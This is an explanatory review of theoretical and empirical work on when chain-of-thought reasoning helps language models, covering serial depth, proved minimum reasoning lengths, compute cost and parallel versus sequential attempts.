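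Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so if it had a method with polynomial work and a span of some fixed power of log n, every problem in P would have one too. Planning in general Markov decision processes, where each action determines the odds of the next state and the reward, is also P-complete.

Researchers define "inherently serial" differently. Li and colleagues include the five-card task because its span appears to grow with the list of swaps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for problems whose span exceeds every fixed power of log n, and calls the card task serial only in a "weaker, logarithmic sense". The difference matters to a forecaster because the 20 rounds for a million swaps might fit into the layers of a large model, but a million strictly dependent steps would not.

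P-complete problems also differ in how much parallel computation can shorten them. P-completeness doesn't rule out reducing n steps to a span of √n, which would be 1,000 for a million steps. Cryptographers make a much stronger assumption about iterated squaring, in which one squares a number n times and keeps only the remainder each time. They believe that under suitable conditions no parallel method can skip more than a vanishing fraction of the squarings.

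### Shortcuts that training does find

The five cards are an example of a finite automaton, the kind of machine that recognises a regular language. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) asked how few layers a transformer needs to imitate such a machine for T steps. They define a shortcut as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than T. The tree always provides a shortcut whose depth grows with the logarithm of T.

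Many automata have shortcuts of constant depth. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem, a kind of prime factorisation for automata, breaks every automaton down into simple parts. In "solvable" automata, the parts are counters that wrap around and memory cells that the input can reset. One layer can simulate either kind of part, and the number of parts doesn't depend on T. For example, the order of four cards breaks down into three counters modulo 2 and one modulo 3. The order of five cards doesn't break down this way, and a constant-depth solution for it would imply TC0 = NC1.

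Some shortcuts need even fewer layers than the factorisation suggests. For example, a robot in a corridor might move left or right unless a wall blocks it. A model can track the robot's position with two layers, however long the corridor, by finding the last time the robot touched a wall and adding up the moves since then. Liu, Ash and colleagues found attention heads in trained models that located these wall contacts.

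They trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, with input sequences of length 100. For every automaton, including the one for the five cards, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. The more complex automata needed more layers, and training was unstable. They trained each model on at most a million sequences, far too few for it to memorise the answers.

These solutions were brittle. Models trained on parity with roughly equal numbers of ones and zeros lost accuracy when the proportion changed. Apparently they counted the ones and looked up whether the total was odd, but the lookup didn't include unusual totals. They also failed on longer sequences. Models trained to write down the current state, with attention that favoured recent tokens, stayed accurate in both cases. Written steps can therefore help even when a task has a constant-depth solution.

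### Training with and without written steps

Li and colleagues tested their theorem on one task that parallelises well and three that they expected would not. They trained small transformers of various depths from scratch, with vectors of length 512, for a million training steps on fresh random examples. They trained some models to answer immediately and others to write out the intermediate results first.

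| Task | Answering at once | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Add a list of numbers modulo 2 or 7 | One layer is enough modulo 2; shallow models also do well modulo 7 until the lists get long | Better, above all on long lists |
| Compose permutations of five items | Mostly about 20% accuracy, no better than guessing | Shallow models solve it |
| Square a number repeatedly, modulo a prime below 1,000 | Hard to learn | One layer is enough |
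| Evaluate a random circuit | Worse, especially at low depth | Solved above a small depth |

Written steps also give a model more training labels, one for each intermediate result. To control for this, Li and colleagues trained a third group of models to predict the same intermediate results at the input positions, without writing them down and rereading them. This helped, but the models that wrote their steps still did better on the three harder tasks, and the gap was largest at low depth.

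The pattern matches the theory, but it doesn't show that the one-pass models failed because they had too few layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues got above 99% on permutations of five items, and Merrill and Sabharwal's deeper models also learned to track them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, each permutation was a string of five numbers in brackets, which the model first had to put together, and training didn't start with short lists. Either factor could explain some of the failures.

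The squaring task isn't inherently serial as the researchers set it up, and they concede that it doesn't quite meet the conditions of the cryptographers' assumption. Starting from 3 and working modulo 7, repeated squaring gives 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on, so the answer after any number of squarings depends only on whether that number is odd or even. With a prime below 1,000, every such sequence soon repeats. One pass through the model could in principle count the squarings and look up the answer, but training didn't produce that shortcut.

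### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues hypothesize that progress on many important machine learning problems requires longer chains of dependent steps, not just more parallel computation. They apply this hypothesis to simulation, decision-making and mathematics.

Simulating a system can be hard even when its rules are simple. In Rule 110, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules define the whole system. Predicting a cell's value many steps later is still as hard as evaluating a circuit. The same is true of predicting the motion of idealised billiard balls, because balls and walls can be arranged to act as logic gates.

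One theorem about decisions concerns a game designed for the proof. The player sees a circuit of AND and OR gates with its inputs, and a separate chain of k gates that all output 1. The player commits to the circuit or the chain, picks gates from it, and earns the depth of the deepest gate picked, as long as every picked gate outputs 1. A good first move therefore shows roughly whether the circuit has a gate deeper than k that outputs 1. Running the player in parallel on games with chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would give the depth of the circuit's deepest such gate to within a constant factor. Kirousis and Spirakis showed in 1988 that computing even this rough estimate is P-complete. Unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution, no fast parallel player can guarantee even 1% of the best score in every such game.

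The argument about mathematics is looser. A grade-school word problem, like those in the popular benchmark GSM8K, corresponds to a graph of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones. Evaluating such graphs is P-complete in general. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues infer that answering mathematical questions, including competition problems, is probably inherently serial.

All three arguments concern the worst case, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. A parallel method might solve most instances that arise in practice, or give good enough approximations. In the game, a slow learning process might also discover a strategy that then runs quickly.

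Their rule of thumb is that a problem is likely to be inherently serial if it can be laid out as a chain of simple steps, each depending on the ones before. This seems too generous, since parity and the five cards both fit the description, yet parity has constant span and the five cards have logarithmic span. Systems that look alike can also differ in whether steps can be skipped. In Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. One can jump ahead 1,024 rows by applying the same rule to the two cells 1,024 places away, but no comparable jump is known for Rule 110.

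Worst-case results tell us little about GSM8K, because its problems take only two to eight steps and asymptotic hardness concerns how difficulty grows as problems get large. If a problem uses each intermediate quantity only once, which is probably common, it is also a formula and not a general circuit. Random shuffles are about as hard as the worst ones because inverses make it possible to turn any sequence of shuffles into a random one. This argument doesn't carry over to circuits, because AND and OR gates have no inverses. The hypothesis is most convincing for long, exact simulations with a large state, and least convincing for short questions.

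The best evidence outside theory that some tasks need step-by-step computation comes from experiments with network depth. In a task where a simulated humanoid learned to move, an eight-layer network did better than a four-layer network 16 times as wide. This shows that depth helped on that task, but not that the task is P-complete.

### Which benchmarks gain

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the first large survey of where written reasoning, or chain of thought, helps, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic reasoning, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, as much as 95% of the gain came from items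 where the question or the response contained an equals sign.

The study also separated planning from execution. Models first translated a problem into a formal plan, such as a Python program, and then had to work out the result. On many datasets, having a plan accounted for little of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. Most of the gain came from carrying out the plan step by step, where later steps depend on earlier results. Running the plan in a Python interpreter or a logic solver usually worked even better, so step-by-step reasoning loses part of its advantage once a model has tools.

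In the newest comparable study, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) sorted benchmarks by serial depth and tested Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B and Llama 3.1 8B with and without room for written steps. Accuracy gains from written steps were 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Within benchmarks, accuracy without written steps fell as questions required more dependent steps, while accuracy with them stayed roughly level. This within-benchmark comparison is closer to what the theory predicts than a comparison between subjects, which differ in many ways besides the number of dependent steps.

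The labels are weak, however, because Kurtulush assigned each benchmark a type of computation by judgement, and a language model that classified individual questions agreed only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.29, against a target of 0.7). High scores on MMLU and ARC without written steps may also reflect memorised questions. The Chen, Peng and Wu theorem that inspired the study would apply to these models only for prompts of more than 10^(10^34) tokens, so it can't directly explain the results.

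The 25 tasks of Mehrafarin and Konstas allow a finer check. The scores below are percentages, first without written steps and then with them. Each task's span follows from its structure.

| Task | Span of the best known method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Constant | 41 → 80 | 49 → 79 |
| Chains of people who say that others lie | Constant (parity) | 51 → 92 | 58 → 95 |
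| Boolean expressions | Logarithmic | 58 → 84 | 72 → 95 |
| Multistep arithmetic | Logarithmic | 0 → 66 | 2 → 89 |
| Detecting sarcasm | No agreed procedure | 62 → 71 | 74 → 76 |
| Recommending films | No agreed procedure | 63 → 53 | 66 → 60 |

A task's complexity class is a poor guide to how much written steps help. Counting and parity need only constant depth, yet they gained more than Boolean expressions did. The number of dependent steps in the method a person would write down predicts the gains better, because models often haven't learned the constant-depth shortcut. *When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (2026) suggests that written steps also help more when the same simple rule applies at every step, as in counting.

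A full chain of thought may be longer than necessary. Before the models generated anything, Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated a single hidden state (one of a model's internal vectors) in a direction chosen for each question. Average accuracy rose from 69% and 77% with ordinary chains to 85% and 86%, and the models used about a tenth of the tokens. But they derived each direction from a chain the model had already written for that question, and used the correct answer to select the helpful states. The direction may therefore contain results the model computed in that chain. A direction averaged over all questions of a task gave no improvement.

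Results for newer models with built-in reasoning are more mixed than the 2024 survey would suggest. When models sorted astronomical observations into five classes in *AstroAlertBench* (2026), switching on reasoning raised the scores of Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the largest Qwen3.5 model by 7 to 12 points but lowered the score of the smallest Qwen3.5 model. In *ActuBench* (2026), which uses actuarial exam questions, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 98% with reasoning, but the average gain across six pairs of models was about 3.5 points. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models had no consistent advantage at working out what other people believe. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that written steps brought little or no benefit on visual perception and sometimes lowered performance.

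Span doesn't explain why reasoning should help a model classify stars. The written text may help the model recall relevant facts or compare alternatives. A long chain of dependent steps is a good reason to expect a large gain from reasoning, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that reasoning won't help, especially in the strongest models.

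## How reasoning length and cost grow with problem size

Forecasters who expect a model to need written reasoning also want to know how much, since users pay for every token and wait while the model writes it. A construction that solves a task in T tokens shows that T tokens are enough, but another method might need fewer. To prove a minimum, one has to rule out every shorter chain of thought. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proved minimums for a handful of tasks. Their main proofs don't depend on conjectures like TC0 ≠ NC1, but they do rely on simplified models of the transformer, and which tasks need long reasoning depends on the simplified model used.

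### A minimum length for each question

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for minimum lengths by giving several models maths questions with 31 different instructions, such as to be concise, to use only numbers or equations, or to answer in Chinese. Most questions had a threshold length, which they call the question's token complexity, above which the model answered correctly and below which it answered incorrectly, almost regardless of the chain's style. On one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, and only 2 of the 31 instructions gave results that didn't fit it. With one fitted threshold per question, they could correctly classify 90% to 97% of answers as right or wrong from length alone.

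That fit looks somewhat better than it is, because they scored each threshold on the same answers they had used to choose it, and because any low threshold fits a question that a model gets right under every instruction. A threshold for one question and one model also doesn't show how the number of tokens needed grows with problem size. Theorists therefore define token complexity for a whole family of problems, as the smallest number of reasoning tokens that suffices for every input of size n. This number depends on how much computation a network can do between one token and the next.

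### Bounded attention prefix oracles

Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, proposed a model of that capacity called the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO. Cut the input at any point into a prefix and a suffix. To predict the next token, the last position needs information from both parts, and information from the prefix can reach it in two ways. Positions in the prefix can pass on a summary, which they must compute without seeing the suffix, because a decoder's attention only looks backwards. Positions in the suffix can also use attention to fetch particular tokens from the prefix. A BAPO limits both channels:

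- The prefix bandwidth a is the number of bits in the summary.
- The attention bandwidth b is the number of tokens that attention can fetch.

Formally, a BAPO consists of three functions. The function *f* summarizes the prefix in *a* bits. The function *g* scores each prefix token using only its value, its position and the suffix. The function *h* computes the answer from the summary, the *b* tokens with the highest scores, the suffix and the position of the cut. The answer must be right for every input and every cut. Nothing limits the computing power of *f*, *g* and *h*, so a BAPO measures only how much information must cross the cut.

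A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed a and b are enough at every input length, and BAPO-hard otherwise. Looking up the item at a given position is easy because attention can fetch it. Parity is easy because the summary can be one bit, odd or even. The five shuffled cards have 120 possible orders, so a 7-bit summary is enough for any number of shuffles. Majority is hard because the natural summary is the number of ones so far, which takes about log₂ n bits.

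Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty but makes the reasoning longer. Schnabel and colleagues proved that, with a chain of thought, a two-bit summary and three fetched tokens per step are enough to solve any problem a computer can solve.

### Why a vote needs a long chain

The proof that majority is BAPO-hard uses the pigeonhole principle. Suppose the summary has two bits and attention fetches nothing. An input of ten votes could begin with five votes containing 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1 ones. Two bits allow only four summaries, so at least two of these five beginnings must share one. Suppose the beginnings with 4 ones and 2 ones share a summary, and both are followed by the same five votes, of which 2 are ones. One input then has 6 ones out of 10, a majority, and the other has 4. The network receives the same summary and ending in both cases, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong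 for one of them. For any two of the five beginnings that share a summary, some ending causes this error.

The network might still succeed by using attention to retrieve the votes that differ. To prevent this, the proof adds decoys, which are votes shared by all the beginnings. Because g scores each token separately, the proof can determine in advance which votes would score highest and place decoys there. The decoys contain equal numbers of ones and zeros, so they don't change the majority.

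*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to chains of thought. Each written token can fetch a different set of votes, so the decoys have to cover every step and every possible summary and ending. This takes about 2^(2a+2) · b · T decoys for a chain of T tokens. If T grows more slowly than n, a long enough input has room for all of them. The two inputs then lead to the same first token, which leads to the same second token, and so on to the same final answer. A BAPO with fixed bandwidths can therefore avoid the mistake only if its chain grows at least in proportion to n, written Ω(n).

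The proof gives almost no information about the slope. It guarantees only about one written token for every 64 votes when a = 2 and b = 1, and only about one for every 65,536 when a = 7.

### Minimum lengths for other tasks

Tomlinson and colleagues proved linear minimums for two more tasks and found a fourth that needs much less.

| Task | Question | Proved minimum | Known to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
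| Majority | Do n bits contain more ones than zeros? | Proportional to n | About n log n |
| Triplet matching | Do two numbers in a list of n add up to zero with the last one, counting modulo a given number? | Proportional to n | Proportional to n |
| Graph reachability | Does a path lead from one node to another in a graph with n nodes and m edges? | Proportional to m | About n² |
| Pointer chasing | Where does one end up after following k pointers in a list of n? | More than one step, once k is large | k |

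The extra factor of log n for majority comes from writing each count bit by bit. At practical sizes, a language model can write a whole count as one token, so n tokens would be enough.

The last column uses a stricter version of the BAPO because the original has a loophole. The original can write out a second copy of its input, so that every cut leaves a complete copy on one side. Then f or h, which can compute anything, supplies the answer. This solves any yes-or-no problem in n + 1 tokens, even problems that no computer can solve, so the original BAPO can never prove a minimum above n + 1 tokens for a yes-or-no problem. The stricter version requires that a BAPO can compute the summary piece by piece. It is an open question whether any problem needs more than linear length in the stricter version. "Linear" therefore partly reflects a limit of the proof method, and a hard planning problem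 may need far more.

For pointer chasing, the required length depends on the number of hops, not the length of the list. Following 20 pointers through a list of a million can be done with 20 written tokens, each giving the next position. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that k tokens are enough for k hops, but not that they are necessary. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025) proves that, for a fixed k, single-layer hard-attention transformers need k steps unless the number of attention heads grows roughly as fast as n / log n. A network with more layers could follow several pointers per token.

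### Where the theories disagree

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, use a different simplification, hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring position. They show that one can fix a small part of the input so that the attention heads read from it, and every internal value then depends on only a few of the remaining positions. If the chain is short compared with the input, one can fix those positions too, which determines the answer even though most of the input can still vary.

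This is no obstacle for some tasks, such as computing the AND of a million bits, where a single 0 determines the answer. But parity needs a chain of thought that grows linearly with the input, because one unknown bit can always change the answer. Amiri and colleagues also derived linear minimums for the median of a list, the middle digit of a product and graph reachability. They found that regular languages in AC0 need no written steps, while all other regular languages need linearly many. Their argument also covers majority, because fixing a tenth of the bits cannot determine the result when the numbers of 0s and 1s are close.

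| Task | TC0 bound | BAPO with fixed bandwidths | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | No written steps | Linear | Linear |
| Parity | No written steps | No written steps | Linear |
| Five shuffled cards | More than about log n, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | No written steps | Linear |
| Graph reachability | More than about log n, if TC0 ≠ NL | Linear | Linear |

These results are compatible because they describe different idealised networks. A log-precision transformer can average over the whole input, which makes majority almost trivial, but a hard-attention transformer cannot. The BAPO limits the length of a summary but not its complexity or the serial depth needed to compute it. Tracking a million shuffles is therefore a single easy step in the BAPO, although no fixed number of layers is believed to be enough for it. The TC0 bound does reflect limited serial depth, but it does not account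 for bandwidth.

The evidence is mixed. Schnabel and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini did no better than guessing on majority with 200 bits when they had to answer immediately, which the BAPO predicts but the TC0 bound does not. However, the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained learned majority and failed at parity, the reverse of the BAPO's prediction. The open models that Mehrafarin and Konstas tested performed close to chance at tracking three objects through a few swaps, even though a 3-bit summary is enough for this. A running count of 101 votes takes 7 bits, as does the order of five cards, so the distinction between fixed and growing bandwidth can't explain why a model would fail at one task and not the other at these sizes.

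The most trustworthy predictions are those that hold under all three idealisations, such as the prediction that reachability needs written steps. A problem's membership in TC0 is a poor reason to expect short reasoning. If every item can change the answer, linear growth is the better default, because two of the theories often predict it and models usually work through such tasks one item at a time. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a more realistic kind of transformer could learn much shorter chains for their tasks.

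### What reasoning models use

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on majority, triplet matching and reachability. They used problem sizes of 5, 11, 25, 51, 75 and 101, with 250 "yes" and 250 "no" instances at each size. Every majority problem was decided by a single vote. They left out Claude because Anthropic's interface didn't report the number of reasoning tokens.

With reasoning off or at its minimum, the accuracy of both GPT-5.2 and Gemini soon fell to chance as the problems grew. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect on all three tasks at every effort setting, and its token use grew roughly linearly with problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching at size 101, or 80 to 90 per item, and its accuracy on majority still dropped to about 75%. On BAPO-easy tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list, GPT-5.2 used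 far fewer tokens, and its token use often levelled off as the list grew.

Linear growth in reasoning length fits the theory, but it would also appear if the models worked through every item even when they didn't need to. Limiting the length better tests whether they need to. The researchers switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason visibly in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy at larger sizes. With 200 words, accuracy was nearly perfect at size 101, although the reachability graphs had up to 303 edges. Using less than one word per edge is possible because random graphs tend to have short paths and a search can stop early. The failures at 50 words show that GPT-5.2 couldn't compress its method that far, but another model might be able to.

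GPT-5.2 did badly on Majority because it often didn't count the votes one at a time in its visible answer, even when prompted to. Sometimes it went straight to a total, which could be wrong. Other times it replied that it couldn't provide step-by-step reasoning, presumably because OpenAI had trained or instructed it not to reveal its internal reasoning. Its performance with internal reasoning suggests that it was able to count the votes. A proof that a short chain of reasoning exists therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will write it.

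GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated these measurements on models from late 2026. Other data on reasoning models are consistent with them but less controlled. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on the BAPO-hard tasks of Schnabel and colleagues, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 235B used about 4,000 to 11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles and 20,000 to 61,000 on the hardest. Despite the extra tokens, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 84% to 6% over the same range. Because those puzzles are graded by difficulty and not by size, they can't show how fast token use grows with problem size.

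### From tokens to cost

Each token passes through all of the model's weights, which costs a fixed amount of computation α. It also attends to every earlier token, which costs an amount β for each. Generating T tokens after an input of n tokens therefore costs about

αT + β(nT + T²/2)

if the model stores its earlier results instead of recomputing them. Reading the input adds αn + βn²/2, for a total of

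C(n, T) = α(n + T) + β(n + T)²/2

The quadratic term is small relative to the linear term until the context becomes long. In a standard transformer with L layers and vectors of length d, applying the weights to a token takes α ≈ 24Ld² operations, and attention takes β ≈ 4Ld operations for each earlier token. Attention therefore takes as many operations as the weights once a token has α/β ≈ 6d others before it, or about 50,000 for d = 8,192.

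Suppose such a model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. In units of α, this takes 11,000 for the weights and 1,210 for attention, or 12,210 in total. The table shows how these figures change when the input grows tenfold to 10,000 tokens.

| How reasoning length grows | Reasoning tokens at n = 10,000 | Total cost | Increase in computation | Increase in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
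| Not at all | 10,000 | 24,000 | 2 times | None |
| In proportion to n | 100,000 | 231,000 | 19 times | 10 times |
| In proportion to n² | 1,000,000 | 11.2 million | 918 times | 100 times |

In the linear case, another tenfold increase in input size multiplies the cost by 57, and the factor approaches 100 as attention accounts for more of the total. Waiting time grows too, because the model writes tokens one after another. At 100 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take under two minutes and 100,000 take about 17 minutes.

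The quadratic term may not show up in users' bills. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, and *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, notes that providers sell the amount of reasoning as a setting. At a fixed price per token, the user's bill for reasoning grows only in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens (the last column), and the provider has to set the price high enough to cover the rest of the cost.

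A model can also keep its context short by summarising its notes and dropping the originals. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a transformer working this way can simulate a Turing machine with a context proportional to the memory the machine uses, rather than to the number of steps it takes. In the linear case, capping the context at 20,000 tokens would leave the number of steps unchanged but reduce attention from 121,000 units to at most 44,000, not counting the work of writing the summaries.

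### Proved minimums and best known methods

Any algorithm for a problem gives an upper limit on reasoning length, because a transformer can imitate a Turing machine with one token per step. Simulating the transformer on a Turing machine gives a minimum. By Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound, a Turing machine can simulate T written steps in roughly T² + n² time, so if every algorithm for a problem takes at least n^10 time, the chain must have at least about n^5 tokens. The time hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965, guarantees that such problems exist for every exponent.

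*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved a much finer version. For any reasonable length r(n) of at least n, chains of length r(n)^1.01 solve strictly more problems than chains of length r(n), and the same holds for any exponent above 1. The proof uses padding. Suppose that chains of n^1.1 tokens could solve no more problems than chains of n tokens. Take a problem solved with n^1.2 tokens and add blanks to its input until the new length, raised to the power 1.1, equals n^1.2. By assumption, a chain as long as the padded input would then be enough. The padded input is about n^1.09 symbols long, so n^1.1 tokens would solve the original problem. Repeating the argument would shorten longer and longer chains, until the result contradicted the time hierarchy theorem.

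These theorems rule out a universal cap on useful reasoning length, but they don't show which everyday tasks need long chains. The proved minimum running times for familiar problems are barely above linear, which is too small to imply long chains because the simulation has an n² term. If P ≠ NP, NP-hard problems need chains longer than any polynomial. A forecast still shouldn't assume exponential growth, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which would imply it for some of these problems, is unproven.

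When no one has proved the minimum number of steps a problem requires, forecasters often use the number taken by the best known algorithm, which can fall. People long believed that the schoolbook method, which takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, was the fastest way to multiply. In 1960 a 23-year-old student found a faster one, as Murtagh (2026) recounts in *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. By 2021 Harvey and van der Hoeven had reduced the number of steps to the order of n log n in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, and most experts thought no further improvement was possible. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found algorithm that takes on the order of n(log n)^(1−ε) steps for some small positive ε. Harvey (2026) remarks in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that, unlike this result, most of the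 other surprising results released with it were expected to be true.

The new bound holds for multitape Turing machines, the kind that Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers simulate, so the shortest known chain for very large products is now shorter too. The linear minimum that Amiri and colleagues proved for hard attention is unchanged. A forecaster who had treated n log n as a minimum would have been wrong, but the error would have had no practical consequence so far. vitalik.eth.limo's *What AI math is like* (2026) points out that most of the new AI-found algorithms have constants too large for them to matter at practical sizes.

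Sometimes the number of operations does fall to a proved minimum. The Fourier transform had taken about n log n operations since 1965. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that linear circuits can do it with about n√(log n) operations but not with substantially fewer, as Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. Forecasters can now rule out any further large improvement in that model of computation.

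### Compressing the reasoning or running code

Laboratories train models to use fewer reasoning tokens and usually report the percentage saved. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that if the minimum number of reasoning tokens a task requires grows linearly with input size, any fixed token budget will eventually be too small. Compression can lower the number of tokens per item but can't stop the total from growing. If a laboratory cuts the tokens per item to a quarter, a problem four times as large will take as many tokens as the original problem did before the cut.

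Reasoning can still be shortened considerably. On a set of 500 competition problems, GPT-4o averaged 635 tokens when told to think step by step and 505 when told to be concise. Lee and colleagues estimate that an average of 172 could have been enough if every question had received only the minimum it needed. Part of the saving comes from using few tokens on easy questions, which requires knowing which ones are easy. Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits while writing down only every kth intermediate result. Training worked up to a k of about 3, so the models could skip two results out of three but not many more.

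Larger reductions are possible when a model's reasoning length grows faster with problem size than the task requires. For example, a model that restates a whole file at every step of a pointer chase could write only the next pointer instead, which would lower the growth rate. Looped models may be able to do some of the same work with less compute.

Letting a model run code changes the number of reasoning tokens more than any of the factors above. The model can write the same one-line program to count ten votes or a million. The interpreter still performs a million additions, but that is far less computation than the roughly 140 billion operations a model with 70 billion parameters performs to write a single token. The theorems about BAPOs and hard attention don't cover this case, because they assume the network does all the computation itself.

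How many tokens code saves depends on where the data is. If the votes are in a file, the program can open it. If they are only in the prompt, the model may have to copy them into the program, which again takes a number of tokens linear in the number of votes, although copying is easier than counting. Code also helps less when each item needs judgement. Schnabel and colleagues asked models whether most of a set of hotel reviews were positive. A program can add up the verdicts, but a language model still has to read every review and judge whether it is positive.

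## When many parallel attempts cannot replace one long chain

For some tasks, theory predicts that no feasible number of short attempts will match one long chain of thought. Users can apply extra computing power in sequence, by letting the model write a longer chain, or in parallel, by asking the same question many times or adding padding tokens before a single answer. Both add work, but only the longer chain adds span. Parallel attempts can run at the same time, and they use less compute per token because attention takes more compute as the context grows.

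### Why a vote stays within constant depth

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves this for majority votes. In its task, the model is given a graph and three vertices, s, t₁ and t₂, and must name which of t₁ and t₂ is connected to s. Exactly one of them is, so guessing is right half the time.

Suppose a transformer writes C tokens about a graph of size n, where C doesn't grow with n. Someone runs it n^c times with fresh random sampling and takes the more common answer. A threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can do the same:

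1. One forward pass fits into a circuit of constant depth. To sample a token, the circuit takes some random bits as extra inputs.
2. Writing C tokens stacks C of these circuits on top of each other, which is still constant depth.
3. The n^c attempts don't depend on each other, so their circuits sit side by side. This increases the size, which remains polynomial, but not the depth.
4. One MAJORITY gate takes the vote.
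5. Suppose the vote is right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/n on every input. Repeating it polynomially many times makes errors so rare that some fixed choice of random bits is right on every input of that size. The circuit can have those bits built in.

If a vote among many short parallel attempts could decide connectivity on every undirected graph, the problem would be in TC0. But undirected connectivity is complete for L, so unless TC0 contains L, there are infinitely many graph sizes at which the vote does barely better than a coin toss on some graph. A single chain of polynomial length can search the whole graph and always answer correctly.

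The same limit applies to chains of about log n tokens. With the random bits fixed, each attempt is an ordinary short chain, and by Li and colleagues' argument such chains are also in TC0.

### Long and short chains on bridge graphs

The circuit argument doesn't show how many attempts a somewhat longer chain would need. To estimate this, Mirtaheri and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple search algorithm that can only look up the neighbours of one vertex at a time, and assumed that the length of a chain limits the number of lookups.

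Their hardest graphs have d stages in a row. In each stage, a short road of l edges and a long road of 2l edges both lead to the next junction, and the explorer can't tell them apart in advance. With d = 1,000, the shortest route has 1,000·l edges. By their theorem, an explorer with 1,200·l queries beats guessing by at most e^(−30), or about one part in 10 trillion. A majority vote would need on the order of 10^24 such runs to be right two times out of three. With 2,400·l queries, a single run fails at most about twice in a billion.

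For the explorer, at least, doubling the chain's length can help more than any feasible number of extra chains. The researchers concede that no theory directly supports using the explorer as a model of a transformer. A real transformer can look several edges ahead, so it might see to the end of stages shorter than that distance.

They then trained four-layer transformers on graphs with one to five stages. The short road had three edges, the long road had five, and each junction also had a dead end. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from routes that a search had found, and some from full searches, including the wrong turns. All trained on the same number of tokens. On five-stage graphs, the models trained on full searches always wrote a valid exploration from s to a target. Those trained on routes that a search had found did so 11% of the time, and those trained on shortest routes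 never did.

The reason is that the models couldn't tell the roads apart. The first junction has three unexplored roads. Each later one has four, because the unused road back to the previous junction also starts there. A model that picks at random finds the shortest route with probability

p = 1 / (3 · 4^(d−1))

and the measured accuracy of the shortest-route models followed this formula. Further training on a model's own successful attempts made its chains longer. On three-stage graphs, four rounds of this raised the share of valid explorations from 21% to 92% for a model trained on found routes.

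Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a two-stage graph. They needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they used many tokens to describe their approach. Voting helped only beyond that point. It is less clear whether a chain that is already long should be made longer. In the small models, lengthening the chain was still a more efficient use of tokens than adding attempts, but Mirtaheri and colleagues also write that parallel attempts become more efficient once chains are long enough.

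### When repeated attempts win

Parallel attempts do much better when someone can check the answers. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model writes a correct program 5% of the time, and a set of tests reliably recognises correct programs. The chance that at least one attempt is correct is 64% with twenty independent attempts and 95% with sixty. With enough chips, all sixty take about as long as the slowest one. If the success rate per attempt stays at 5% for larger programs, sixty attempts still give a 95% chance.

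On the bridge graphs, checking a route is easy, but p shrinks by a factor of four with each stage:

| Stages | Vertices connected to s (including s) | Chance that one short attempt succeeds | Attempts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 in 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 31 | 1 in 48 | 143 |
| 5 | 51 | 1 in 768 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 101 | 1 in 786,432 | 2.4 million |
| 20 | 201 | 1 in 825 billion | 2.5 trillion |

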